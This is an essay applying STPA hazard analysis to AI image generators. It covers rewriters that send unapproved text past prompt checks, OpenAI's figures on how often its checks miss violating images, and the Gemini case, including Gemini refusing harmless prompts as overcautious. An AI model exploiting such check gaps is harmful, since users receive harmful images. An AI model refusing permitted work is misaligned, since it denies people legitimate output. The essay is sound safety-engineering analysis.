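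In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat doubt that STPA can find problems of this kind. They applied it to driverless vehicles in a quarry and identified 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified case. They object that STPA examines one control action at a time, so it cannot find dangers that come from a combination of actions or from components with inconsistent views of the situation. UCA-3 partly answers this objection. It concerns one action by the rewriter, but its context includes an earlier action by the check, and the handbook allows such contexts. However, an analyst working on the rewriter still has to remember to list the check's approval as a relevant condition, or the table of combinations will omit it.

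### From the wrong order to a testable constraint

A user asks for a picture of "a woman relaxing at home after a long shift" for a nurses' newsletter. The prompt check finds nothing wrong and approves the request. The rewriter then adds a silk robe slipping off one shoulder, dim bedroom light and an inviting look. The prompt check would have blocked that description, but it runs only on the original request. The generator draws what the rewritten prompt describes, the image check misses the problem, and the user receives a sexualised picture.

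The prompt check has met its component specification, which is to block requests that violate the policy and pass the rest. The rewriter has also met its own, which is to turn a short request into a detailed scene without changing anything the user specified, and the user had said nothing about clothes, light or expression. The developers could test each component on thousands of requests, and both could pass every time. The fault is that the rewriter sends a different text from the one the check approved.

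Forbidding suggestive detail in the rewriter's specification would be worthwhile, but it would not replace a check on the rewriter's output. The rewriter is a language model and will sometimes break its rules, and when it does, its text will still reach the generator unchecked.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain what could cause an unsafe control action or lead to a hazard in some other way. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons a controller might act unsafely: it fails physically, its decision rules are flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. They warn against listing single factors such as "verdict missing". Such a list hides how the factors combine and turns the exercise back into an FMEA. Each scenario should explain how the unsafe action comes about. Two scenarios for UCA-3 show that similar events can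 have different causes.

In **Scenario 1**, the software that runs the rewriter has a wrong process model. The prompt check approves the original request and sets a marker to "approved". The software receives this marker correctly but applies it to everything produced in that turn of the conversation. The stored value is still "approved" after the rewriter adds the robe and the bedroom, although the check approved only the original words. The software therefore sends the expanded prompt to the generator, and the product delivers a sexualised picture.

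**Scenario 2, missing feedback.** The developers never connected the rewriter to the check, so the check never receives the expanded prompt and never returns a verdict on it. The rewriter's software has no information about whether the new text is acceptable, not even a misleading marker, and it sends the text by default. The safety team cannot see the problem either, because its logs contain only the original request. When a user complains, the team finds a harmless request and a bad picture, and may spend weeks adjusting the generator or the image check.

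Real products can have gaps in this second kind of information. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. A developer who relies on that response to investigate complaints would have no rewritten text for prompts of 30 words or more. This limit applies to outside developers, and Google's own checks may well have access to more.

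Both scenarios explain why the rewriter sends text that it should hold back. STPA also covers how a safe decision could go wrong afterwards. Thomas and colleagues sort scenarios into four classes by where the problem lies: the controller's behaviour, the feedback it receives, the path its command takes, or the process that receives the command. Scenario 1 belongs to the first class and Scenario 2 to the second. In the third class, for example, the rewriter might wait for approval while a system that automatically repeats failed requests sends an older, unapproved version. In the fourth, the generator receives approved text but draws something else.

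Inverting UCA-3 gives a controller constraint, which is a rule for the behaviour of one component:

**C-3:** The prompt rewriter must not send an expanded prompt to the generator until the prompt check has approved that exact text.

The word "exact" makes the constraint testable. Software can compute a short code from the text the check approves and another from the text the generator receives. Changing one character changes the code, so the two codes must match for every picture. Testers can also replace the rewriter with a stand-in that adds an obviously forbidden sentence to harmless requests. If the generator receives that sentence, the fault is probably in the order of the steps rather than the check's judgement, because the check should easily recognise it.

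Running the rewriter a second time and checking that output would not be enough. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to a service built on DALL·E 3, notes that rewriting is not deterministic, so the same request can produce different text each time. In an example from Google Cloud, a single request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes produced two different expanded prompts, one for each picture, and each prompt would need its own approval.

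In the first scenario, developers must tie the verdict to a particular text so that it expires when the text changes. In the second, they must build the missing connection. The test of matching codes would detect either fault, but developers need the scenarios to know what to fix.

Published descriptions of real products show several arrangements. In 2023 OpenAI described classifiers for DALL·E 3 that examined messages between ChatGPT and its users, and listed prompt rewriting as a separate measure. This is compatible with the order in UCA-3 but does not establish it, because other safeguards, such as lists of blocked words, may have covered the rewritten text. Microsoft's service, which closed in March 2026, revised the prompt before filtering it, but the fault would remain if the filter still read the original. Microsoft says only that the filter "evaluates the prompt", which could mean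 either version.

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Images 2.5 comes closest to C-3. One set of checks examines the request before it goes to the generator. A monitor then checks "all text and image input provided to the image generation tool" and blocks generation if any of it violates policy. This wording covers text that a rewriter has added, and it should also cover material from the thinking mode that OpenAI introduced with Images 2.0, which can search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing. To confirm that the product meets C-3, an auditor would still need to know whether any later step can alter the text.

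The constraint adds a second reading, which takes time. The check may also now refuse a harmless request because of something the rewriter added, and that refusal is H-3. The developers could give the rewriter the reason for the rejection and let it try again, refusing the request only after several failed attempts. The check can reject only what its policy covers, so the product can satisfy C-3 and still deliver a picture that demeans people in a way no policy forbids.

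## What published STPA studies of image generators found

The rewriter example was invented, and its inventor chose where the faults lie, so finding the missing approval cannot show how well STPA works on a real product. Most of the published evidence on image generators comes from researchers led by Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University. They first asked people in the industry what they thought of the method, then tried it on image generators, and later wrote a guideline for applying it to any kind of AI system.

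### What practitioners thought of the method

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each. Participants then discussed how they might apply each method to a system they had already assessed. None had expertise in safety engineering, so their answers are first impressions.

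They agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that lacked it. Their companies had no common definition of risk, and a product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harm while engineers think about failure. Many liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and their values, and some liked its fixed list of ways a control action can be unsafe.

Most of their doubts were about the companies. Product teams are rewarded for launching features, and one manager thought a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" to do this kind of analysis. STPA seemed more foreign to them than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before trying it. A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA's second step requires.

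Participants also asked how either method would work for systems with no defined use or very many uses, such as text-to-image models. A team can partly solve this problem by defining hazards at the point of delivery, as in H-1 of the worked example, but that does not address harms that depend on where people put the picture afterwards.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic spoke to eight practitioners for an earlier study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). They reached a less favourable conclusion, that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems, although they thought the field needed frameworks of some kind.

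### The 2023 case study

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues gave practitioners some of the concrete evidence they had wanted by applying both STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image service for professional artists. Most of their information came from workshops with 15 artists from six countries and hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed image generators. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, integrating the generator with other models, and using the finished service. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on the results.

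| Stage | Control actions examined | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| Model integration | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Artists' use | 3 | 9 | 11 |

Each method produced 47 entries. The researchers were illustrating the methods and did not try to make the lists complete, so the equal counts do not mean that the methods are equally good.

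Rismani and colleagues used the same losses at every stage: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They derived these from what artists and developers said they valued, and did not separately consult the people the pictures might show. Dignity is not on the list, so a demeaning picture counts only if it causes one of the listed losses, such as damage to the company's reputation. An analyst who starts from these losses has less reason to look for demeaning pictures than one who starts from L-1 in the worked example.

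For data processing, the FMEA covered the filters that remove unwanted material from a training set, such as sensitive records, adult pictures and non-English text. It included the effects of each filter removing too little, too much or nothing, or doing something unintended. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications.

FMEA also gave the researchers a ranking of failures, which STPA does not provide. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. A complete failure to filter sensitive records scored 80, while inadequate filtering scored 315 because the researchers judged it more likely and harder to detect. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they would still help a team with limited time decide what to fix first.

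The STPA diagram for the same stage included people as well as filters. A responsible-AI team sets requirements for the data, and a product team designs the filters and chooses their thresholds. STPA identified an unsafe control action that the FMEA missed, in which the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The resulting training set could contain poor picture-caption pairs, harmful content or too narrow a range of people, even if every filter worked as its designers intended.

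This is a good example of what STPA is supposed to find, but the comparison is not quite fair to FMEA. The FMEA began with a list of filtering steps that did not include the handover between the teams. If the analyst had added "agree the requirements" as a step, it would have been obvious that this step could happen too late. STPA has an advantage here because drawing a control structure makes an analyst ask who gives instructions to the product team.

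Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. Changes in vocabulary often begin in marginalised groups, so a generator trained on the filtered data might not recognise the words that artists from those groups use. They knew of no earlier discussion of this problem in image generators. They also thought their findings about late or missing communication inside companies were new to the literature, partly because companies keep such matters confidential.

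The researchers checked their results against published research and press reports. They counted a problem that others had already reported as support for the analysis and an unreported problem as a possible discovery, so the check could not show that an entry was wrong. They acknowledge that full validation is hard because the method is meant to predict events that have not happened.

### What the case study did not test

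The integration analysis is the closest to the worked example. Its hypothetical product has a prompt classifier, an image generator and an image classifier, and both classifiers look only for adult content. The six control actions are setting the threshold for each classifier, designing new filters for each, setting the generator's design parameters, and limiting what the generator may draw. A human team performs all six on a model, so none of them runs from one model to another while the product handles a request.

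The analysis could therefore find that somebody had chosen a bad threshold before launch, but not that one model had passed unapproved text to another. The imaginary product had no rewriter, which was a reasonable simplification because the paper appeared in August 2023, two months before OpenAI described how ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. As a result, the study offers no evidence on whether analysts would find a fault like UCA-3 without being told where to look.

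The researchers began by listing hazards, as is normal in STPA, and one of the three was "System generates an unsafe image." The analysis therefore didn't discover that the product might return an unsafe picture. It could only discover how that might happen.

The paper prints eight of the 16 unsafe control actions for this stage. Five of those eight lead to an unsafe picture, all because a filter has the wrong threshold or acts too late. Three involve the prompt filter, which has nothing to catch when the prompt is benign. The other two involve the image filter, which might catch the picture but does not show why the generator produced it. The two printed entries about the generator lead only to poor pictures or to users being unable to make pictures they want.

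One of the causes the researchers describe is a more useful finding about emergent harm. In their diagram, the product team adjusts the generator but receives no feedback from the image classifier, which belongs to the responsible-AI team. An adjustment could make the generator draw more sexual pictures, and the product team might not know if the classifier blocked most of them. The second scenario for UCA-3 has a similar gap in the safety team's logs.

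The third stage follows a filmmaker who uses the service to plan a video for a client. Its nine unsafe control actions include the client sending requirements late, the filmmaker giving up after a few disappointing pictures, and the finished video spreading misinformation. None describes a harmless prompt that returns a harmful picture. The FMEA of this stage lists the generation of unsafe images as a possible failure, but does not explain how the parts of the product could combine to cause it.

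The analysis appears to have been a first attempt. The table for this stage scores each entry against four hazards, but the text defines only three. Rismani and colleagues call the whole exercise a proof of concept. Four of them had done FMEA and STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Such analyses normally rely on engineers with inside knowledge of the system, but these relied on interviews and published documents.

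The study did not include a test against later incidents, but OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 gives a rough idea of how the integration analysis might do. The analysis already listed unsafe pictures as a hazard, which would include the suggestive picnic pictures, but it could not have covered the rewriter's unwanted additions to scenes. A proper test would need a complete analysis of the product in which the incidents occurred, dated before they happened.

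### A guideline for AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned their experience into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. It draws on three cases: a statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and the use of image generators for storyboards. The researchers drew three control diagrams for each case.

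The sepsis case shows why the diagram has to include more than the model, since the software's place in it depends on the hospital's rules. A warning that doctors are free to ignore is feedback that helps them decide. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning becomes a control action and the system has authority over them.

The image case appears to be a reworking of the 2023 study, since it uses the same numbers of interviews and artists and lists the same six losses. It therefore adds less evidence than an independent repeat would. The guideline recommends drawing losses from published lists of social harms and from research with affected communities, which might well have put dignity on the list.

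PHASE sorts unsafe control actions into three classes:

- **Functional:** a controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump cannot release the dose a patient needs.
- **Poor design decisions or misuse:** a developer or user makes a bad choice, such as a filter threshold that lets harmful pictures through.
- **Communication and coordination:** people lack the right information or enough time, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements.

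These classes are easy to understand, but they sort the actions by cause, which STPA doesn't examine until its fourth step. In UCA-3, for example, the rewriter could send unapproved text because its software malfunctioned, because a designer put the check in the wrong place, or because two teams each thought the other had arranged a second check. An analyst who assigned UCA-3 to one class at the outset might not look for the other causes. The researchers also report that functional actions were the most common, and an FMEA would look for many of the same malfunctions.

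The study's main conclusion is that STPA's concepts and steps "readily apply" to AI systems with a few adaptations. The three cases support a modest version of this, since the researchers could draw the diagrams and fill in the tables for three very different kinds of model. They concede, however, that developers do not control what a model learns, which makes it hard to draw a boundary around the model itself. The cases do not show how well the method applies, because the study did not give the same systems to another team or compare the results with those of another method.

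Rismani, Dobbe and Moon claim that PHASE lets analysts examine a system as a whole, account for social causes and harms, trace a harm to the people able to prevent it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes. The best example of tracing comes from the image case. In its training-data diagram, a responsible-AI analyst sends safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to data scientists, but no feedback returns from the data scientists to the analyst. This gap suggests a specific remedy, which is to have someone approve the finished data. The researchers support their claim about new hazards only by argument, since they do not report repeating an analysis after a system had changed.

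Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, and the researchers used their comments to make its language clearer. The researchers say the trial also helped validate PHASE, but they don't report which hazards the students found or missed. A trial with four readers is too small to show that newcomers to the method will produce a reliable analysis.

Rismani and colleagues also warn that a poor analysis could give false assurance or help a company justify an unsafe design, and they call for industry standards on quality. They posted the paper in October 2024, and it appears to have remained a preprint. A general standard for STPA, SAE J3307, followed in 2025 and sets out the steps and expected deliverables of an analysis in any industry. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes auditors using a worksheet based on that standard to examine an STPA project that was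 not producing the expected results. They found clear gaps in how the team had carried out the method. The audit came about partly by luck, because an influential insider knew STPA.

### Later studies of generative products

More recent work has moved towards language models and agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks). *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a modified STPA, with help from a language model, to a trail assistant built on ChatGPT. It notes that most earlier work concentrates on the model and its development. This is true of much of the 2023 case study.

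Charnetzki (2025) lists hazard scenarios for language models that look up documents before answering. In one of them, the system "generates unacceptable content in response to a benign prompt". The scenarios are meant for reuse, so a team with a similar product would be less likely to overlook this problem, but it would still have to work out how its own product could cause it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of parts combining to cause harm. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. An agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues due to attend, but its email reveals the reason for the change. There is no attacker, and the agent is supposed to read the calendar, change events and send emails.

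To anticipate such leaks, Doshi and colleagues derived losses from stakeholders' values, as in STPA's first step, and asked which behaviour could cause them. They then wrote rules precise enough for software outside the agent to enforce. For example, an email must leave out any information that is private to someone other than its recipient, and the agent must notify every attendee whenever it changes an event. They built a formal model of the agent and had a program search its possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings.

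This study goes further than the image studies because it tests whether a proposed constraint prevents the harm. It is weaker evidence for STPA as a whole, since the researchers adapted the method and their account goes from losses to requirements without a control diagram or a table of the four types of unsafe control action. They also limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents. An image product that will draw almost anything is closer to a general-purpose agent. Software can label a calendar entry as private and track that label through the system, but no comparable label marks the words that will lead a generator to draw something demeaning.

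*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to analyse hazards. Its control structure is closer to the one in the worked example. The controllers include the language model, a layer that validates its work, a gate that controls report exports, and an engineer on call. One hazard is that the tool emails a report with unresolved validation errors. UCA-3 has the same form, with an expanded prompt in place of the report and the prompt check in place of the validator. The paper shows that analysts can treat automated parts as controllers of one another during operation, which the 2023 integration analysis did not attempt for image generators.

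## Harms that arise between the parts: the Gemini case and layered safety checks

Six months after Rismani and colleagues published their 2023 case study, Google's chatbot Gemini failed in a way that their diagram would probably have missed, because it had no prompt rewriter. Gemini had been drawing people for about three weeks when users noticed that it showed the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. It also drew medieval British kings of unlikely origins and racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 (Ars Technica, *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*, 2024). Complaints spread on 21 February 2024, and Google stopped the tool from drawing people the next day (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). Many of the later requests came from people who wanted to embarrass Google, but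 their prompts were harmless.

### Google's account

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google built the feature on the image generator Imagen 2 and tuned it to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. Google also wanted it to suit users all over the world, who may not want to see only one ethnicity when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog.

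The tuning meant to add variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". In the worked example's terms, this leads to H-2, a picture that contradicts something the request settled. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. This leads to H-3, no picture at all.

Some complaints could come from either fault. For example, one user quoted by Morris could not get a picture of a white man. Gemini might have refused the request or drawn someone else, and the two faults would need different remedies.

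### Tuning or rewriting

Raghavan writes only of "tuning", which could mean retraining the generator, changing the instructions of a language model that rewrites prompts, or both. If Google retrained the generator, the fault lay inside a network that nobody can inspect line by line. But if a language model added the words, the fault lay in the connection between two parts of the system, which an analyst could have drawn as an arrow in a diagram.

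Most outside observers assumed a rewriter was responsible. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into a request before the generator receives it. It based this on how similar products worked and on one user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. The user's claim is weak evidence because chatbots can invent such descriptions. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treats the rewriting as a fact without giving a source. Mobile World Live reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said only that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly" to historical figures.

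The most detailed description comes from Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, a hostile article that relies on unnamed employees. It matches Google's post where the two overlap, but the post does not confirm the rest.

| Part | What it apparently did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Recognised a request for a picture and passed it on | Solana |
| Prompt rewriter | Added a range of ethnicities to the request | Solana; Ars Technica infers it; Google mentions only tuning |
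| Image generator | Drew the people described | Google names the generator; its role here is an inference |
| Checks | Looked for forbidden content such as self-harm and real people, and found none | Solana |

If Solana is right, the prompt check ran after the rewriting. Gemini would then have satisfied C-3, which requires the check to approve the exact text the generator receives. The check could still have approved a prompt for an Asian soldier in the German army of 1943, because the policy did not cover historical accuracy. The failure therefore matches UCA-2 in the worked example, where the rewriter adds attributes that the request has already fixed.

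Experiments on other products support the inference. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 756 groups of people from historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders each group included. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the groups, with and without one of two phrases calling for diversity. Software judged which of seven racial categories appeared in each picture. Without a diversity phrase, 64.9 percent of the judgements for DALL·E 3 matched the historical record. With either phrase, 56 to 57 percent did. Stable Diffusion's share fell less, from 63.7 percent to 60.8 percent with one phrase and 58.6 percent with the other.

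A few added words can therefore make historical pictures less accurate, although more than a third of the judgements were wrong even without them. Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people. Their gender results are less reliable because they report the same four scores for both generators under one of the phrases, probably through a copying error.

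They also tried a remedy in which a language model received retrieved facts about who had taken part in the event and added them to the instructions before DALL·E 3 drew anything. Accuracy on race rose to 68.6 and 69.5 percent for the two diversity phrases, higher than with no diversity phrase. In STPA terms, the controller gave better commands once it had the information it had lacked about the people it was describing.

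With DALL·E 3, outsiders can sometimes tell which part added a detail, because they can read the expanded prompt. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked it for "a successful person" 20 times. Every picture appeared to show a young white man in business clothes. The rewriter typically added the suit and the office, but none of the 20 expanded prompts mentioned race, gender or age, so those details came from the generator. The same comparison could have settled the question about Gemini if Google had published its expanded prompts.

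The division is less clear in newer generators with a built-in language model. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined the default instructions that such models receive along with each request. Removing these instructions weakened the gender associations in the model's internal representation of a neutral request. The instructions had therefore pushed neutral requests towards stereotypes before image generation began. An analyst can show the instructions as an arrow in the diagram, but their effect depends on what the network has learned.

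Gemini is an imperfect example of an emergent harm, even if Google did use a rewriter. Suppose the rewriter's instructions called for a range of ethnicities in every picture of people. A careful reader could have thought of the Founding Fathers and predicted the result from those instructions alone, without a diagram. But the reader would still have had to examine the rest of the product to learn that no later part compared the picture with the original request.

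### Whether an analyst would have listed it

STPA is well suited to this case because it requires analysts to identify when giving each control action would be unsafe. Gemini's designers had a reason to add variety, and STPA would have made them look for requests where variety was wrong. Raghavan gives easy examples, such as a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog". Google's proposed repair also resembles a rule derived from an unsafe control action. According to Morris, Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts but would tune the tool further for historical contexts.

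An analyst in late 2023 could also have learned from OpenAI's experience. OpenAI had inserted hidden diversity terms into prompts since July 2022, and Ars Technica notes that the first results were sometimes awkward. In its October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI warned that automatic rewriting may "alter the meaning of the prompt". In one example, a user asked for tiny potato kings, and the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a crowd of potato citizens.

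OpenAI also tested whether the rewriter added race and gender to the prompts that should have them. Somebody has to decide which prompts those are, which is much the same task as writing the context of an unsafe control action. On a test of how well the rewriting matched OpenAI's ideal, the launched version scored 64.0, while a version with a second rewriting model scored 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI chose the simpler version partly because it was faster, which shows that a company can foresee a problem and still accept some of it.

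The context that mattered is easier to identify in hindsight. OpenAI's warning about meaning was general, and its examples were potatoes and an elderly man in a park rather than historical scenes. An analyst might have written "when the user has specified an ethnicity" and stopped there. That condition would miss a request for a German soldier in 1943, because its wording leaves ethnicity as open as a request for someone walking a dog, and only knowledge of history separates the two.

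History is only one of many such contexts. Baum and Villasenor note that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should not show the same mixture of people. Family portraits raise a similar problem, as the example of the four Korean sisters shows. An entry such as "when the subject of the request determines who should appear" would cover all of these, but it would not tell a tester which requests to try. The sisters example also doesn't show foresight, because it came after the Gemini case.

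A rewriter can also respond to a context that analysts are unlikely to list, because they think about what a request means rather than how it is phrased. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt called for a diverse group, though slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed one. When they asked for "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity. The words "a group of" seem to have caused the difference.

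Even so, a competent analyst would probably have written the general entry, and history is an obvious place to test a component that assigns race to people. The fault was easy to reproduce, so a few historical prompts would have revealed it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). He added that the revised tool was at least 80 percent better on the test cases Google had covered. Like the analyst's entry, that figure depends on which cases somebody thought to include.

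Google may have foreseen the problem. Solana reports that people close to the project said the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. Dave Willner, former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the people doing this work at Google probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Google has not publicly confirmed either claim. If they are true, the failure lay higher in the control structure, with the people who set the launch date and the feedback that should have reached them. An STPA diagram should include those people, who would not appear in a list of test prompts.

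### The same checks on different pictures

A company that distrusts its rewriter can rely more on the checks around it, but how well a check performs depends on what the other parts send it. The clearest published evidence comes from OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The test compared instant mode, which draws more or less directly from the request, with thinking mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first.

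OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements per picture to decide which ones violated policy. For each violating picture, OpenAI then determined whether the image check would have caught it and whether the prompt check would have caught its prompt. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

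| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Both checks did worse in thinking mode, and the prompt check missed more than half of the violations. Yet the share of safe output hardly changed. OpenAI says there were fewer violating pictures to catch because it had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

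OpenAI does not explain why the checks caught a smaller share of what remained, but the likely reason is that the easy cases were gone. Suppose a generator produces 100 forbidden pictures, 80 blatant and 20 subtle, and a check catches 95 percent of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, or 86 in all. If the generator then stops producing 70 of the blatant pictures, 10 blatant and 20 subtle ones remain, and the same check's catch rate falls from 86 percent to about 65 percent.

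The real figures fit this explanation. Thinking mode produced about 153 fewer violating pictures per thousand than instant mode, but the number that got past both checks fell only from 8.7 to 8.4 per thousand, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost all of the reduction was therefore in pictures that the checks would have stopped anyway. Another possible contributing cause is that thinking mode can develop a request considerably before drawing, so a forbidden detail might appear in the picture with little trace of it in the user's words.

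In instant mode, the two checks together missed 3.9 percent of violating pictures. At that rate they would have missed 18 of the 464 in thinking mode, but they missed 58. An FMEA that treated detection as a fixed property of the checks and reused the old score would have seriously underestimated the misses. STPA would not have supplied the right number either, since that required a new measurement. But it could have identified a mistake by the people in charge, such as "the safety team keeps the old thresholds when the product team introduces a new generator mode".

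Engineers often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. If two checks miss pictures independently, the share that both miss is the product of their separate miss rates. The image check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures in instant mode and the prompt check missed 156. In thinking mode the numbers were 107 and 242 out of 464. Independence would therefore give:

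*Instant: 87/685 × 156/685 = 2.9%, or about 20 pictures*

*Thinking: 107/464 × 242/464 = 12.0%, or about 56 pictures*

The observed figures were 3.9 percent (27 pictures) and 12.5 percent (58 pictures). The checks were close to independent in thinking mode. In instant mode they shared somewhat more misses than independence predicts, though an excess of seven pictures may be partly chance. The prompt check in instant mode would have caught 69 percent of the pictures that the image check missed, compared with 77 percent of all violating pictures, so it was still useful as a second check, but a little less than its overall score suggests.

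These numbers are a poor guide to ordinary use, as OpenAI stresses, because the prompts were attempts to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI has since published cards for Images 2.5 and 2.6, but the calculation matters here for what it implies about benign prompts, which contain nothing for the prompt check to find. If that check misses every case in which a benign prompt produces a harmful image, the product of the two miss rates equals the miss rate of the image check, and the two checks together protect the user no better than the image check alone.

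The image check may not catch a picture like Gemini's soldiers either. Both checks enforce the same policy, so if it does not forbid historically false pictures, both will pass them every time. Adding a third check that enforces the same policy would not help.

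## What it would mean to enumerate the hazards

In slides for SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, Google describes the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". If this were true of image products, a team could finish its analysis before launch and know that it had missed no kind of harmful picture. But people can mean different things by a complete list:

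- **Types:** the ways in which any control action can be unsafe. STPA has four.
- **Contexts:** the conditions that make a particular control action unsafe, such as the prompt check having approved only the original request.
- **Outputs:** the harmful pictures themselves, or the prompts that produce them.

The list of types is short and complete, and a list of every output is impossible, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the contexts can be listed. The number of possible 1,024 by 1,024 pixel pictures in 24-bit colour has more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these pictures would look like noise, but the rest would still be too many for anyone to sort through.

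### The argument for a complete list

The case for completeness needs four premises:

1. Every hazard comes from inadequate control.
2. The diagram shows every control action.
3. The four types cover every way a control action can be unsafe.
4. The analyst finds every context in which each type occurs.

In Leveson's theory, the premise that harm results from inadequate control is close to a definition. Whenever a demeaning picture reaches a user, an analyst can say that some controller should have prevented it. This makes the premise hard to refute, but also useless for predicting which pictures will be demeaning.

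Some hazards don't begin with an unsafe control action, so even a perfect table of these actions would leave out cases where the rewriter sends harmless text and the generator draws something harmful. Analysts look for those cases in the fourth step, where the lists are less strict. Thomas and colleagues give examples of what might go wrong in each class of scenario, but label them "not a checklist".

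Leveson and Thomas do not claim that the control structure diagram will be complete. An analysis can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and the analyst adds to the diagram as gaps appear. Some mistakes in the diagram matter little. For example, an analyst who draws a control action as feedback should still find the same scenarios when looking for missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas also note that control structures usually omit purely physical relationships, such as two components being close enough for fire to spread between them.

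The diagram in the worked example doesn't show any software that repeats failed requests, yet such software sent an unapproved prompt in one of the loss scenarios. That scenario came from general knowledge of how online services behave, so an analyst without that knowledge could have missed it.

Analysts leave some things out deliberately, because a diagram of everything would be useless. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. A diagram with only four boxes immediately showed that a controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions. But Holthaus also found that teaching people to choose the right level of detail was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. Analysts who choose different levels will start with different lists of control actions.

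Leveson and Thomas give no proof where they claim that this list of four types is complete, but one is easy to give. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command can be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time. Any other fault, such as braking too hard or on one side only, counts as a command that is wrong in itself.

The number four is chosen for convenience. In a chapter of *An STPA Primer*, John Thomas uses only two basic types, "provided" and "not provided", and treats timing as a further detail. The checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* has six entries, because it separates wrong timing from wrong order, and stopping too early from continuing too long. All of these lists cover the same possibilities. They are complete because a control action must be either provided or not provided, but that does not help anyone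 find a particular hazard.

The handbook offers no comparable proof that an analyst has found every context. Leveson and Thomas say that each type may have no unsafe control actions, one or several. Their table for an aircraft's automatic brakes lists three under "provided": braking during a normal takeoff, braking too weakly after landing and braking unevenly after landing. Nothing in the method shows that these are the only three. Thomas and colleagues' teaching templates supply the controller, the type and the control action, then leave a blank after "when" for the context.

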